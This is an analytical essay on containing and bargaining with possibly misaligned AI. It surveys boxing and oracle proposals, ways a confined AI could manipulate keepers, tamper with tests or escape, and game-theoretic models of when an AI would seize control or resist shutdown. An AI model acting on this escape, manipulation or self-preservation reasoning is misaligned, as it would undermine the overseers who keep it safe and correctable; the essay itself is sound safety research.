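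Some researchers want to use satiable goals. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that badly wants high scores on its work. Developers can easily give high scores, so they could promise the AI one for every task unless they caught it undermining their control. The idea resembles feeding people so that they don't need to steal. It would fail if the AI also had larger ambitions. Suppose 90% of its unwanted motives were easy to satisfy and 10% were ambitious. Satisfying the 90% would leave the ambitious 10% to drive its misbehaviour, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict.

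Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. It might still always want more, but it would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. Whether it can ever be satisfied therefore matters less than how likely a rebellion is to succeed.

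Neither proposal is meant for a superintelligence that humans have left alone. Redwood Research expects a high risk that even AIs with easily satisfied wants would take control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. They might trust their own power more than the developers' promise to keep satisfying those wants. Forethought says that its condition for peace would not hold for an AI that was almost certain to succeed if it rebelled.

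### What kind of care training might leave

Carlsmith thinks that training on human writing, besides perhaps leaving a trace of kindness, makes an AI's goals less likely to be completely alien. Evolution could not make early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene, whereas an AI learns concepts like honesty and helpfulness early enough in training for them to shape what it comes to want. He also observed in November 2025 that when AIs had misbehaved, they had mostly been pursuing recognisable goals, such as finishing the task. He still thinks it quite plausible that AIs' motives will turn out to be strange in important ways.

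In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add examples, meant as illustrations rather than predictions, to Soares's point that an AI could care a little in the wrong way. People who love nature might still get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might first change some things about it. An AI that wanted, among millions of other things, for free people to get what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. Or it might decide that all animals count as people about equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

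Several of their examples are horrible but leave people alive, so they better support the claim that slight care might not give people good lives than the claim that it would not prevent extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning about goals also gives some support to Christiano's argument from slight care. If an AI's faint interest in pi can decide what happens to a galaxy because the AI has no other use for the galaxy, a faint preference for living humans might decide what happens to Earth, since the AI would give up so little by sparing it. The preference would still have to meet Soares's condition that it be for actual living humans.

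### Power, and whether to build at all

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, raises a similar worry without relying on insatiable goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts with an AI that wants to preserve itself. While the AI is too weak to overpower people, both sides may gain from a deal. But if it wants to be as sure of surviving as possible, the deal will probably last only until the AI can take over.

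Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each knows that the other could destroy it. That reason for peace disappears if one of them finds a way to destroy the other without retaliation. Bengio and colleagues think AI is closer to an invasive species than to a predator, which has a stake in its prey because it will starve if it eats them all. Predators and prey live in different ways, whereas companies are designing AIs to do the same things people do. When a newcomer with large advantages moves into a native species' place, the native species tends to end up with a smaller role, if it survives at all. Bengio and colleagues present human extinction as a real possibility, while Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a near-certainty.

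They conclude that people must not build superintelligent agents until they find a way to make them safe by design. As an alternative, they propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

The philosopher William MacAskill disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about both the danger and the remedy. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1% to 40%, which he considers high but not extremely high. He would pursue many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow AI development at its most dangerous stage. He asks how anyone can be confident that these measures would not be enough, even with help from AIs and the time gained by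 controlling them, and that only a global halt would make a real difference.

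## The case for confining it and limiting contact

MacAskill hopes to gain time by controlling AIs, as do most people who want to confine a superintelligence. Few of them think confinement would work forever. They argue that a developer who doesn't yet know an AI's goals should keep it where it can do little harm, and study it and work on those goals in the meantime. The developer doesn't have to guess whether the AI would choose to spare people, as long as it can't yet hurt them.

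### Programs that might leak

Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, traces the debate about confining AI to 1973, when the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to run a program so that it could pass information only to its caller, meaning whoever had set it to work. For example, someone who runs a borrowed program on private accounts wants the totals but doesn't want the program to send the figures anywhere else. Under Lampson's rules, a confined program calls no other program, and if it has to call an untrusted one, that program must be confined too. He also distinguished legitimate channels, such as a text terminal, from covert channels, which can carry information even though nobody designed them to.

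Lampson made an exception for the caller because a program that adds up accounts can't do much to the person who reads the total. Much of the later debate about confinement concerns this exception, because a superintelligence might do a great deal to the person who reads its answers.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied the idea to superhuman machines in 1986. He suggested confining them so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution" and thought it could not work. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. After a few years of thought, the prisoner could surely give "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.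 If a master took an hour to reply, the prisoner would have 114 years to plan the next message.

Vinge called this prisoner only weakly superhuman, because it is an ordinary mind running fast. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after running at high speed for a thousand years, and he expected a better kind of mind to differ from ours as profoundly as ours differs from a dog's.

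The prisoner's plan works only if his masters keep asking for advice and act on it without fully understanding it. Vinge's example is therefore a stronger objection to a permanent arrangement in which people come to depend on the AI's advice than to a short experiment to study the AI.

### A world with nothing leaking out

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers considered cutting the AI off from the real world altogether. He went through several ways of building a superintelligence and favoured simulated evolution inside a virtual world that people create and watch. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of the talk, he called direct programming "really hard", learning "still hard", and evolution "where my money is". He also considered evolution the safest route, because the AI could do what it liked in its own world without affecting ours, provided that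 nobody built in a way out, like the "red pill" in *The Matrix*.

The article Chalmers published the next year was much less hopeful. He argued that an AI that has no effect on people is no use to them. They have to at least look at it, and when they do, information leaves the box and affects them. A box that leaks nothing is therefore either impossible or, if nobody ever looks inside, pointless. The article drew 26 commentaries, and Chalmers replied to them in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

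A leak matters because people control whether the AI gets out. It could tell them about the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save if they gave it access to the outside world. If it understood human psychology, it might not even need to speak, because it could behave in whatever way would persuade the people watching to let it out.

Chalmers concluded that information must not leak in either. Nobody should talk to the AI or give it human texts, and the designers of its world should leave as few signs as possible that anyone had designed it. Even this might fail, because a superintelligence might notice signs they had missed, or plan for the possibility that it had designers without seeing any. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would. But he thought confinement was more likely to work with earlier systems, around human level or somewhat above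 it, and he still recommended virtual worlds as almost certainly safer than giving such systems bodies.

Keeping information from leaking in is much harder now than it looked in 2010, because AI has not developed the way Chalmers expected. An AI that evolved in a sealed world might know nothing about people, but today's systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including a good deal about how people think and probably most published work on confining AIs. Developers could train a system on narrower data, but this would be a form of Bostrom's stunting and would make the system much less useful.

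Virtual worlds would have been expensive too, because simulating a whole physical world in detail takes an enormous amount of computing. Chalmers suggested a design that needs less computing, like a video game's, where one process runs a simple physics and another runs the minds. AIs that examined their own bodies in such a world would find no brains there, and would probably conclude, like Descartes, that mind and matter are separate. The design also has a practical advantage, because an AI that can't find its own mind would struggle to improve it.

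### Asking it questions

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, working with Bostrom at Oxford, published *Thinking inside the box*, an analysis of oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. Writers on the subject contrast oracles with genies, which carry out their owners' wishes, and sovereigns, which act in the world on their own goals. An oracle looks safer than either because a person decides what to do with each answer. Anyone who proposes an oracle still accepts that some information will get out, and has to decide how much.

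An oracle is useful only through its answers, but those answers are also how it influences people. If a doctor asks how to treat a patient and changes the treatment because of the reply, the oracle has affected the patient through the doctor. An oracle would be perfectly safe if its answers never changed what anyone did, but then there would be no reason to build it.

A confined AI's influence depends partly on how many different messages it could send. One yes-or-no answer allows two possible messages, and twenty answers allow 2^20, or 1,048,576. A page of English has about 3,000 characters, and information theorists estimate that ordinary English carries very roughly one bit per character, so the AI could plausibly write something like 2^3000 different pages, or about 10^900. Even when people decide how many messages are possible, the AI chooses which one they receive.

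Suppose some chemists have a numbered list of a million compounds and ask an oracle twenty questions, each of which halves the list. If the list includes a cure for a disease and a slow poison that would pass all the chemists' tests, the oracle's answers can lead them to either one. Cutting the number of questions to ten would leave nearly a thousand compounds, which would make it much harder for the oracle to steer the chemists to the poison, but also much harder for them to find the cure. Any limit on the number of answers has this drawback, because it takes exactly as much information to point to one compound as to the other.

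Limiting the oracle to twenty answers is still much safer than letting it write a page. The chemists wrote the list themselves, so the oracle can't propose a compound of its own, plead, bargain or change the subject, all of which it could do in free text.

Limiting each answer also achieves little if operators keep asking questions. One yes-or-no answer a day allows 2^365 possible sequences in a year, or about 10^110. Operators could reset the oracle after every answer so that it can't remember its progress on a plan. This would make a long plan harder to carry out, though an identical copy might work out the same plan again each time. The amount of information in an answer also doesn't measure the stakes, since a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit whether the question is which film to watch or whether to start a war.

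### Answers that people can check

Chalmers was right that a useful box has to leak information, but people might still be able to keep the leak small and easy to inspect. Yampolskiy (2011) took this approach in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposing a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it.

One of his ideas is to ask only "safe questions". In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer and could develop and test either one without the AI in about three years. The scientist thinks both are equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first. Anyone could guess the answer, and a wrong guess would only delay the cure by about three years. The answer is a single bit, so it would be hard to hide another message in it. If exactly one of the treatments works, a truthful oracle saves an average of a year and a half compared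 with tossing a coin.

Yampolskiy's question is safe only if the scientist is right about both treatments. Suppose one of them appears to work but causes fatal illness thirty years later. A coin flip would land on it half the time, whereas a hostile oracle that knew about the illness could choose it every time. An answer that a person could have given can still be harmful, because the oracle may know things about the options that the person doesn't.

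People are safer when they can check the answer itself. Suppose they want the two prime numbers that multiply to make a certain 600-digit number. Finding them may be far beyond any method people have, but a simple program can multiply the two numbers, confirm that both are prime and destroy any answer that fails. If the rules also say that the smaller number must come first, only one answer can pass. That answer is as long as a paragraph, but the AI can't choose any of its digits and can only decide whether to answer correctly. The AI's freedom therefore depends on how many different answers would pass the check, and the length of an answer is a poor guide to that number.

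Few useful questions are like this. A theorem can have many valid proofs, and an oracle could choose among them for reasons of its own. If people read only the checker's verdict, they would learn that the theorem is true but not why. A new drug is harder to check, because no test of it is as decisive as multiplication. Developers would most like to check whether an AI has good goals, but nobody has found a way to express that in a form a simple program could verify.

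A few checkable answers could still be very valuable, and this is probably the best reply to Chalmers's dilemma. But an oracle limited to such answers would be a specialised tool, far from the general adviser that most people imagine. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that oracles in general might be safer than AIs that are free to act, but could still be dangerous.

### What a box has to do

Chalmers and the Oxford group mostly asked whether confinement was possible in principle. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy treat it as a security engineering problem, as they did in a shorter paper the year before. They want a container in which developers can safely test an AI without knowing its motives or capabilities.

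Such a container has to control what information goes in. Babcock and colleagues point out that building an advanced AI creates new kinds of sensitive information. Developers would not want the AI to learn how its tripwires work, for example, because it could then avoid them. They would also need to guard any information it could use to manipulate the staff.

Controlling what comes out of the AI means controlling more than its official answers. In the strictest version, the AI can't send anyone a message complex enough to manipulate them. Untrained people nearby also need protection, since they may not realise that an ordinary-looking output could be meant for them. Babcock and colleagues suggest that even an alarm that detects an attempted breach might have to hide the details from the operators, presumably because the AI could have written those details for them to read.

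The tests also have to be reliable, and isolation alone can't ensure this. Babcock and colleagues argue that keeping an AI's computers off the internet does nothing to stop it from interfering with the tests, the monitoring or the hardware. A misaligned AI has a strong reason to interfere, since developers will release it if they think it is safe. The container therefore needs internal barriers between the AI and the instruments that measure it. These barriers can protect the record of what the AI did, but an AI that suspects a test can still behave better than it would outside until the test is over.

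Containment has to be cheap and convenient enough that people will use it. A researcher who finds the container a nuisance may disable an essential part of it to get on with the work. Babcock and colleagues therefore want the container to run with the tools that AI researchers already use, and they describe light, medium and heavy levels of containment so that developers can match the precautions to the danger. The heavier levels are safer but allow less useful work.

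Vinge had described the same trade-off in competition between companies or countries. He argued that if the rules built into a machine's mind were strict enough to make it safe, it would be clearly less able than an unrestricted machine, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind. The same objection applies to confinement. A developer that allows its AI twenty answers a week will probably lose business to one that allows unlimited conversation, unless both must follow the same limit.

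No single barrier has to meet all these aims. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining several mechanisms that work in different ways, so that a flaw in one does not open the whole container. Turchin (2021) borrows a similar approach from nuclear power stations, which have several levels of defence in case one fails. His levels include confining the AI, limiting its abilities and designing it to fail safely. He thinks such a design could probably hold an AI of about human ability, but not a superintelligence.

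### Time to work on its goals

Babcock and colleagues agree with the critics that containment is "not a long-term solution for AI safety". They cite Vinge, along with Yudkowsky's games in which a person playing a confined AI tries to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. They want to use containers to test more lasting kinds of safety. One is value learning, in which an AI works out what people value and promotes it. Another is corrigibility, in which an AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist them. An AI with both properties would not need a box. But developers seldom get complicated software right at the first attempt, and without a box they would have to test that attempt on an unconfined AI.

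Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an AI is misaligned and would do terrible harm if free, and that a box would stop such an AI four times out of five. The box would then cut the risk from 10% to 2%. That success rate has to hold against an AI that is trying to get out, so years of holding well-behaved AIs would be little evidence of it.

The benefit can also disappear if developers take bigger risks because of it. If they switch on an AI with a 50% chance of being misaligned because they trust the box, the risk is back to 10%. Confinement is a good reason to worry less about an AI that developers would have built anyway, but not to build a more dangerous one.

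In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) dismisses risk reductions of this kind, writing that where human survival is concerned, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is hard to accept literally, since a 2% risk of catastrophe is much better than a 10% risk. But 2% is far too high to count as a guarantee, and if people took that risk with each new AI, the total risk would grow. He also reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary, citing Bostrom.

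Bostrom treats capability control as a supplement to motivation selection because people are unlikely to want to keep a superintelligence confined permanently. Many of the benefits they hope for, such as cures for diseases or an end to poverty, would be easier to achieve if it could act in the world. The more freedom they give it, the more their safety depends on its goals rather than on its confinement. If it becomes capable enough to escape, their safety depends entirely on its goals. Confinement can protect people while they work on those goals, but it does not improve the goals by itself.

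Researchers have mostly studied whether a box could hold a superintelligence, and have paid less attention to whether its owners would let it out. However secure the box is, they might open it without any persuasion from the AI, because a competitor has just released its own system or because a free AI would earn more.

The value of the time that confinement gains also depends on how fast the AI thinks. If it thinks a million times faster than its keepers, a month of their research gives it the equivalent of more than 80,000 years to think. For AIs in a virtual world, Chalmers suggested that if early systems turned out to have bad properties, people could slow the simulation down while they worked on different systems elsewhere. He preferred this to switching the simulation off, which he thought would be a form of genocide if the AIs inside were conscious. If the AIs turned out well, people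 could lower the barriers gradually, beginning with limited communication and only later giving them bodies and access to their own code.

Slowing an AI down also slows its useful work, so a developer in a race would be reluctant to try it. Yampolskiy himself estimates that confinement might give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. That time is likely to be most useful while AIs are still near human level, when confinement has a reasonable chance of working and developers can learn from observing the AIs. Even then the confinement needs to be strong, because the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in 2026 were far from superintelligent.

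## Whether a promise not to interfere could be believed

Non-interference requires humans and an AI to trust each other, whereas confinement, while it holds, doesn't require humans to trust the AI. Both sides might prefer peace and still end up fighting, because neither knows whether the other will keep its word. Political scientists have long studied the same problem in wars between states.

### A war neither side wants

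In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks what stops rational leaders from reaching a settlement when war harms both sides. Barnett relied on Fearon's answer to argue that AIs and humans with different goals could usually settle.

Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over resources worth 100. If they fight, the AI has a 60% chance of winning everything, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. On average, fighting would leave the AI with 60 − 10 = 50 and humans with 40 − 10 = 30. Both would do better under any settlement that gives the AI between 50 and 70 and humans the rest, such as 55 for the AI and 45 for humans. The range is 20 wide because the two sides' combined losses from war would be 20, so a more destructive war would leave more room for a deal.

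The deal can become impossible if the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its own chance at 80%, while humans think each side has a 50% chance. The AI now expects 70 from a war and won't accept less. Humans expect 40, so they won't give the AI more than 60. No split satisfies both, even though at least one side's estimate must be wrong. With these costs, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 120% or less, and here they add up to 130%.

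Sharing information may not settle a disagreement about who would win, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and may also need to hide where that strength lies. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt. Fearon cites a historian who suspects that the Japanese army's deliberate secrecy was partly responsible. Similarly, if an AI's best hope of winning was a weakness that humans had overlooked, it could prove its strength only by telling them about the weakness, which they would then fix.

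A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose they know that the AI's chance of winning a war is 60% today and will soon be 95%. By then the AI can expect 95 − 10 = 85 from a war, so humans will keep at most 15. If they fight today, they can expect 30. To avoid a war now, the AI promises to leave humans 40 forever, which both sides prefer to fighting today. But when its chance reaches 95%, the AI will do better by fighting than by keeping its promise, and nobody will be able to make it keep it. Humans can foresee this and attack before then, or the AI can foresee their attack and attack first.

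Fearon argues that the growth in power does not cause such a war by itself. If a rising power could make binding promises about its later conduct, it could secure peace while it was still weak. In this example, humans have a reason to strike early whenever they expect the AI's chance of winning to rise above 80%. The dangerous time is therefore before the AI becomes a superintelligence, while humans can still hope to win.

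He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He finds this a less convincing cause of war because states can usually compensate the loser in other ways.

### Why an AI would be hard to bargain with

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to misaligned AIs with roughly human abilities. He argues that the usual obstacles to a bargain would be especially serious.

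Humans would struggle to estimate their chances in a war with AIs. Developers often measure AIs with multiple-choice tests, and nobody knows how to turn a score of 90% into a probability of winning a war. Humans also have no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Some familiar weapons would be useless, since a germ that kills people does nothing to a computer. Developers also have little insight into how an AI arrives at its plans, and those plans may change when the AI leaves the conditions they tested it in.

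Uncertainty alone does not prevent a deal, because two sides that are equally unsure might still settle on the same estimate. Goldstein recognises this but gives reasons to expect their estimates to differ. An AI may analyse evidence quite differently from a person. Many people may also assume AIs will always be docile, and so treat victory as certain. In the example above, humans who thought they were certain to win would offer the AI no more than 10, which it would accept only if it put its own chance of winning at 20% or less.

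Power is also likely to shift quickly. AIs improve as developers train them with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and increasingly help to build their successors. A sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual growth because it gives the two sides no time to adjust the terms. A side that expects to lose power may attack early, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor rather than face a nuclear-armed Iraq.

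Some bargains change the balance of power between the parties. Two countries can't easily split a strategic hill, because whoever gets it will be stronger in the next dispute. Goldstein thinks an off switch would cause the same difficulty. An AI that agreed to have one would become weaker, and so less able to hold humans to whatever they promised in return. Letting the AI improve itself even a little would weaken humans in the same way.

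A promise of non-interference is an extreme bargain of this kind. The more faithfully humans kept it, the faster the AI could grow, and the sooner it would be strong enough to ignore its own promises to them. Humans who noticed this happening would be tempted to break their promise while they still could.

Goldstein's other concern is how the two sides would recognise a limit. If you ask people to pick the same number above zero without talking to each other, they tend to choose 1. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices focal points, and argued that enemies use them to keep wars small. For example, an army that stops at a shoreline signals a limit more clearly than one that stops in the middle of a plain. Enemies may also spare each other's cities, but an AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare. Goldstein suggests giving AIs physical territory, partly so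 that both sides would have a border to respect.

A promise not to interfere also has to define interference. Deleting the AI would clearly count. It is less clear whether a government would be interfering if it rationed electricity in a heatwave, or a company if it developed a rival product. People might do either without thinking they had broken the promise, and the AI might think they had.

### Attack or ignore

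With the law professor Peter Salib, Goldstein built a simpler model in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), in which humans and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by doing anything that keeps the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control, and the AI attacks by doing anything that might keep humans from pursuing theirs. A side that ignores the other pursues its own goals without interfering.

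| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Humans and the AI get the most in total, 6,000, if they ignore each other. But even if the AI is certain that humans will leave it alone, it gets more by attacking them (5,000) than by ignoring them (3,000). If it is certain that they will attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

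In this game, a promise not to interfere fails even if the AI fully believes it, because the AI then knows it can attack humans without being attacked by them.

The result depends on the payoffs, which Salib and Goldstein chose for illustration. They assume that the winner can use what the loser would have consumed, that fighting causes losses, and that attacking is better than being caught unprepared. They accept that other games might fit the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

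A legal right not to be switched off might help. In Salib and Goldstein's model of this right, the AI chooses between attacking and obeying, while humans choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it. Humans who exploit the AI make it work mostly on their own goals, but the right protects it from the worst treatment. If humans exploit the AI and it obeys, its payoff is 1,500 and theirs is 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by attacking, and humans would get only 3,000 by ignoring it, so the result is peaceful, though grim for the AI.

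This peace also depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone, the AI could get 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000 by obeying. In this version of the model, non-interference therefore puts humans in danger.

Even this peace depends on the game's payoffs. The right moves some wealth from humans to the AI but creates none. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to ignoring it, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. In the original game, an attack on a passive opponent yields 5,000, which is enough. When Salib and Goldstein lower that figure to 3,999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of the right can satisfy both sides. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a government could not know whether the right would work.

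The AI would also have good reason to doubt that the right would last. Humans give something up whenever they respect it, and the more generous it is, the more they would gain by repealing it. If they also expect the AI to grow stronger, they have a reason to repeal the right soon.

### Making peace pay

If an AI broke a contract not to fight and destroyed humanity, no courts or people would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that humans and AIs make small contracts that courts can enforce. For example, an AI that wants computing power might design a vaccine in exchange for time on a company's machines. If the company took the vaccine and refused to provide the time, the AI could sue. The AI would also need the rights corporations already have to own property, so that its owner couldn't confiscate its earnings, and to sue for injuries, so that customers couldn't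 get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. Attacking a peaceful partner is worth 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, so both do better to keep the peace if they expect to trade at least that many times. Barnett had proposed similar rights for similar reasons. Salib and Goldstein add that many small deals might succeed where one large promise fails, because neither side stakes its survival on any one of them.

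The arithmetic leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later rewards less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so no number of trades can match the 5,000 gained by attacking. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. The arithmetic also treats the attacker's prize as fixed, although an AI that had seized every factory could presumably go on producing things with them.

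Evidence from human affairs makes it plausible that trade can restrain people who dislike each other. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with one another have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But the people in both cases could also hurt each other, and neither group could do all the other's work.

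The proposal would also involve a lot of interference with AIs. Salib and Goldstein would deny them the right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep comprehensive privacy. They suggest that regulators could require AIs to disclose how they use their computing power, and could fine those that broke the rules. An AI with an insatiable goal would probably regard a ban on improving itself as serious interference.

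Their argument applies to AIs of moderate power, which have a real chance of defeating humans but also something to lose. They set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Granting rights to such AIs would make no difference, they write, because "We are dead either way." But they think a superintelligence might still find human work useful if its computing power were scarce, and so might not belong in this group. Goldstein draws a similar limit in his paper on war, where he remarks that models of conflict don't apply to humans who step on anthills.

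Fearon's arithmetic suggests that if an AI had a 99.9% chance of winning a war over something worth 100, and would lose only 0.1 by fighting, it would accept no less than 99.8 in a settlement. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the AI would bother to bargain over the remaining 0.2.

### When belief would be enough

Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag, but only if the other does too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither hunter gains by letting down a partner who cooperates, so a believable promise to cooperate is very useful.

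Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the standoff between humans and a powerful AI as a game of this kind. Humans can trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or seize control. Peace can be stable only if the AI would lose by seizing control from humans who trusted it. If it would gain, or even break even, humans who know this will try to shut it down first, and the AI will expect them to.

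To see when the condition holds, suppose the AI earns a reward of 1 each year until humans shut it down, which they do with probability *p* in any year. It values each year's reward at γ times the previous year's, where γ is below 1. If it cooperates, its future is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)). If it seizes control, it loses an amount *C* in the attempt, misses the first year's reward and then earns 1 a year forever, so its future is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. Saklakov assumes that an attempt always succeeds.

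With γ at 0.99 and a 1% yearly risk of shutdown, cooperating is worth about 50 years' reward to the AI, and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*. The AI does better by seizing control unless doing so would lose it more than about 49 years' reward. Even a modest risk of shutdown therefore gives an AI that thinks far ahead a strong motive to seize control.

Suppose humans promise never to shut the AI down and it believes them completely. With *p* at zero, cooperating is worth 100 to the AI, while seizing control is worth at most 99, even if the attempt itself involves no losses. This is the best mathematical case for non-interference, since the promise alone is enough to make cooperating the better choice.

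But the AI would have to be very sure that humans wouldn't shut it down. If it would lose 10 years' reward by seizing control, it must put the chance of shutdown below about one in 800 a year. If it could seize control without losing any reward, the chance would have to be below about one in 9,800 a year. A promise that humans would probably keep for the next few decades would not be nearly reliable enough.

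The calculation also assumes that a takeover would not raise the AI's yearly reward, so its only gain would be safety. If taking what humans own would raise that reward by a tenth, seizing control would be worth 108.9 − *C*. The AI would then attack whenever *C* was below 8.9, even if it was certain that humans would never interfere with it. Whether the AI faces a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game therefore depends largely on whether it wants what humans have, and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the optimists about that.

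Meeting Saklakov's condition makes peace possible but does not ensure it, because in an assurance game each side may still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein's game becomes an assurance game once AIs have the right to trade, so it can be used to calculate how much trust peace requires. If future trade is worth 5,100 to the AI, it should attack when it thinks humans are more than about 9% likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%. An imperfect promise may therefore be enough if both sides would gain much more from peace than from a surprise attack.

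Humans also need to be confident in the AI. Saklakov points out that if they suspect a harmless AI of planning a takeover, they still have a reason to shut it down. The AI then has to account for their mistakes as well as their intentions.

### Locked up and left alone

In Salib and Goldstein's model, a developer cannot combine a promise not to harm an AI with keeping it in a secure box, because total control counts as an attack, just as deletion does.

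Confining the AI first and freeing it later is more promising, but neither side can easily commit to it. The developer can promise to release the AI after ten years of good behaviour, but may then find that a useful, well-behaved AI is worth more confined. The AI can promise to behave once it is free, but by then it will be much harder to stop, so it will have less reason to keep its word.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, agree with the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig that trying to keep an AI under control could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. They propose reducing control gradually, as parents do with a growing child, until humans negotiate with the AI and no longer constrain it. This would let both sides learn from small tests of trust. But each step would also give the AI more power,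 and an AI, unlike a child, might eventually be able to overpower everyone on Earth.

Confining an AI does the most damage to trust if the AI would otherwise have been peaceful, because confinement gives it a new reason to fight. If it was going to attack anyway, confining it loses no goodwill that mattered. A developer would therefore like to confine only the AIs that would attack, but has to choose before knowing which ones those are. Confining an AI because of this uncertainty may be sensible, but the people who do it can't also expect the AI to believe that they intend to leave it alone.

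### One company is enough

These models treat humanity as a single player, but separate companies and states could each break a promise not to interfere. The promise is therefore only as reliable as the least reliable of them.

Companies would have a strong motive to break a promise not to interfere with an AI. Under current law, an AI belongs to whoever made it, and owners may delete or modify their software as they please. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner keeps the whole benefit of replacing the AI, but if the AI retaliates, it may target anyone it expects to take the owner's side. That could mean everyone, since police and governments would probably help the owner.

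Suppose a company would gain $1 billion by replacing its AI, with a 1% chance of provoking an attack that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, so the replacement is a bad decision for humanity. But if the company's owners would bear only a thousandth of the damage, their expected cost is $100 million, and they can expect to come out $900 million ahead. Owners who understand the risk and aren't reckless could still replace the AI. Yudkowsky's quiet AI in the woods, which its developer would replace with a more useful one, is a mild version of the same problem.

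The number of parties that have to refrain from interfering also matters. Imagine fifty companies and states that could interfere with a superintelligence, each 99% likely to keep its promise in any given year. The chance that all fifty keep it is about 60% for one year and below 1% for ten years. To get the yearly risk down to the one in 800 from the earlier example, each could break its promise only about once in 40,000 years.

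This may be too pessimistic, because a superintelligence might be able to tell one offending company from the rest of humanity and stop it without harming anyone else. It would have more reason to show restraint if governments reliably took its side against the company. But governments would then have to inspect laboratories, punish their own companies and police one another to protect a possibly misaligned AI.

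States would be harder to hold to a promise than companies because they have no court above them. Saklakov also notes that rival groups of humans may fear each other's use of an AI more than they fear the AI itself, and may race to win it over or build their own. The problem may be worse with several AIs. Saklakov conjectures that one with something to gain from a takeover could draw all the others into conflict.

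### What would settle the question

Making the promise more believable is worthwhile only if an AI would no longer gain by attacking once it was sure that humans would leave it alone. If it would still gain, only its goals or its fear of losing can protect people. Whether it would still gain is therefore the most useful thing to know.

Developers could test whether trust matters using AIs too weak to be dangerous. For example, they could make an AI an offer it could check, such as a guarantee that they would not delete it if it admitted having goals they didn't want. They could then compare its behaviour with that of an identical AI that had received no offer, or an offer it had reason to doubt. If only the believable offer made AIs more honest or less inclined to resist retraining, that would be evidence that trust matters. It would not show that the same AI would keep a bargain once it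 could win a war, because its incentives would have changed.

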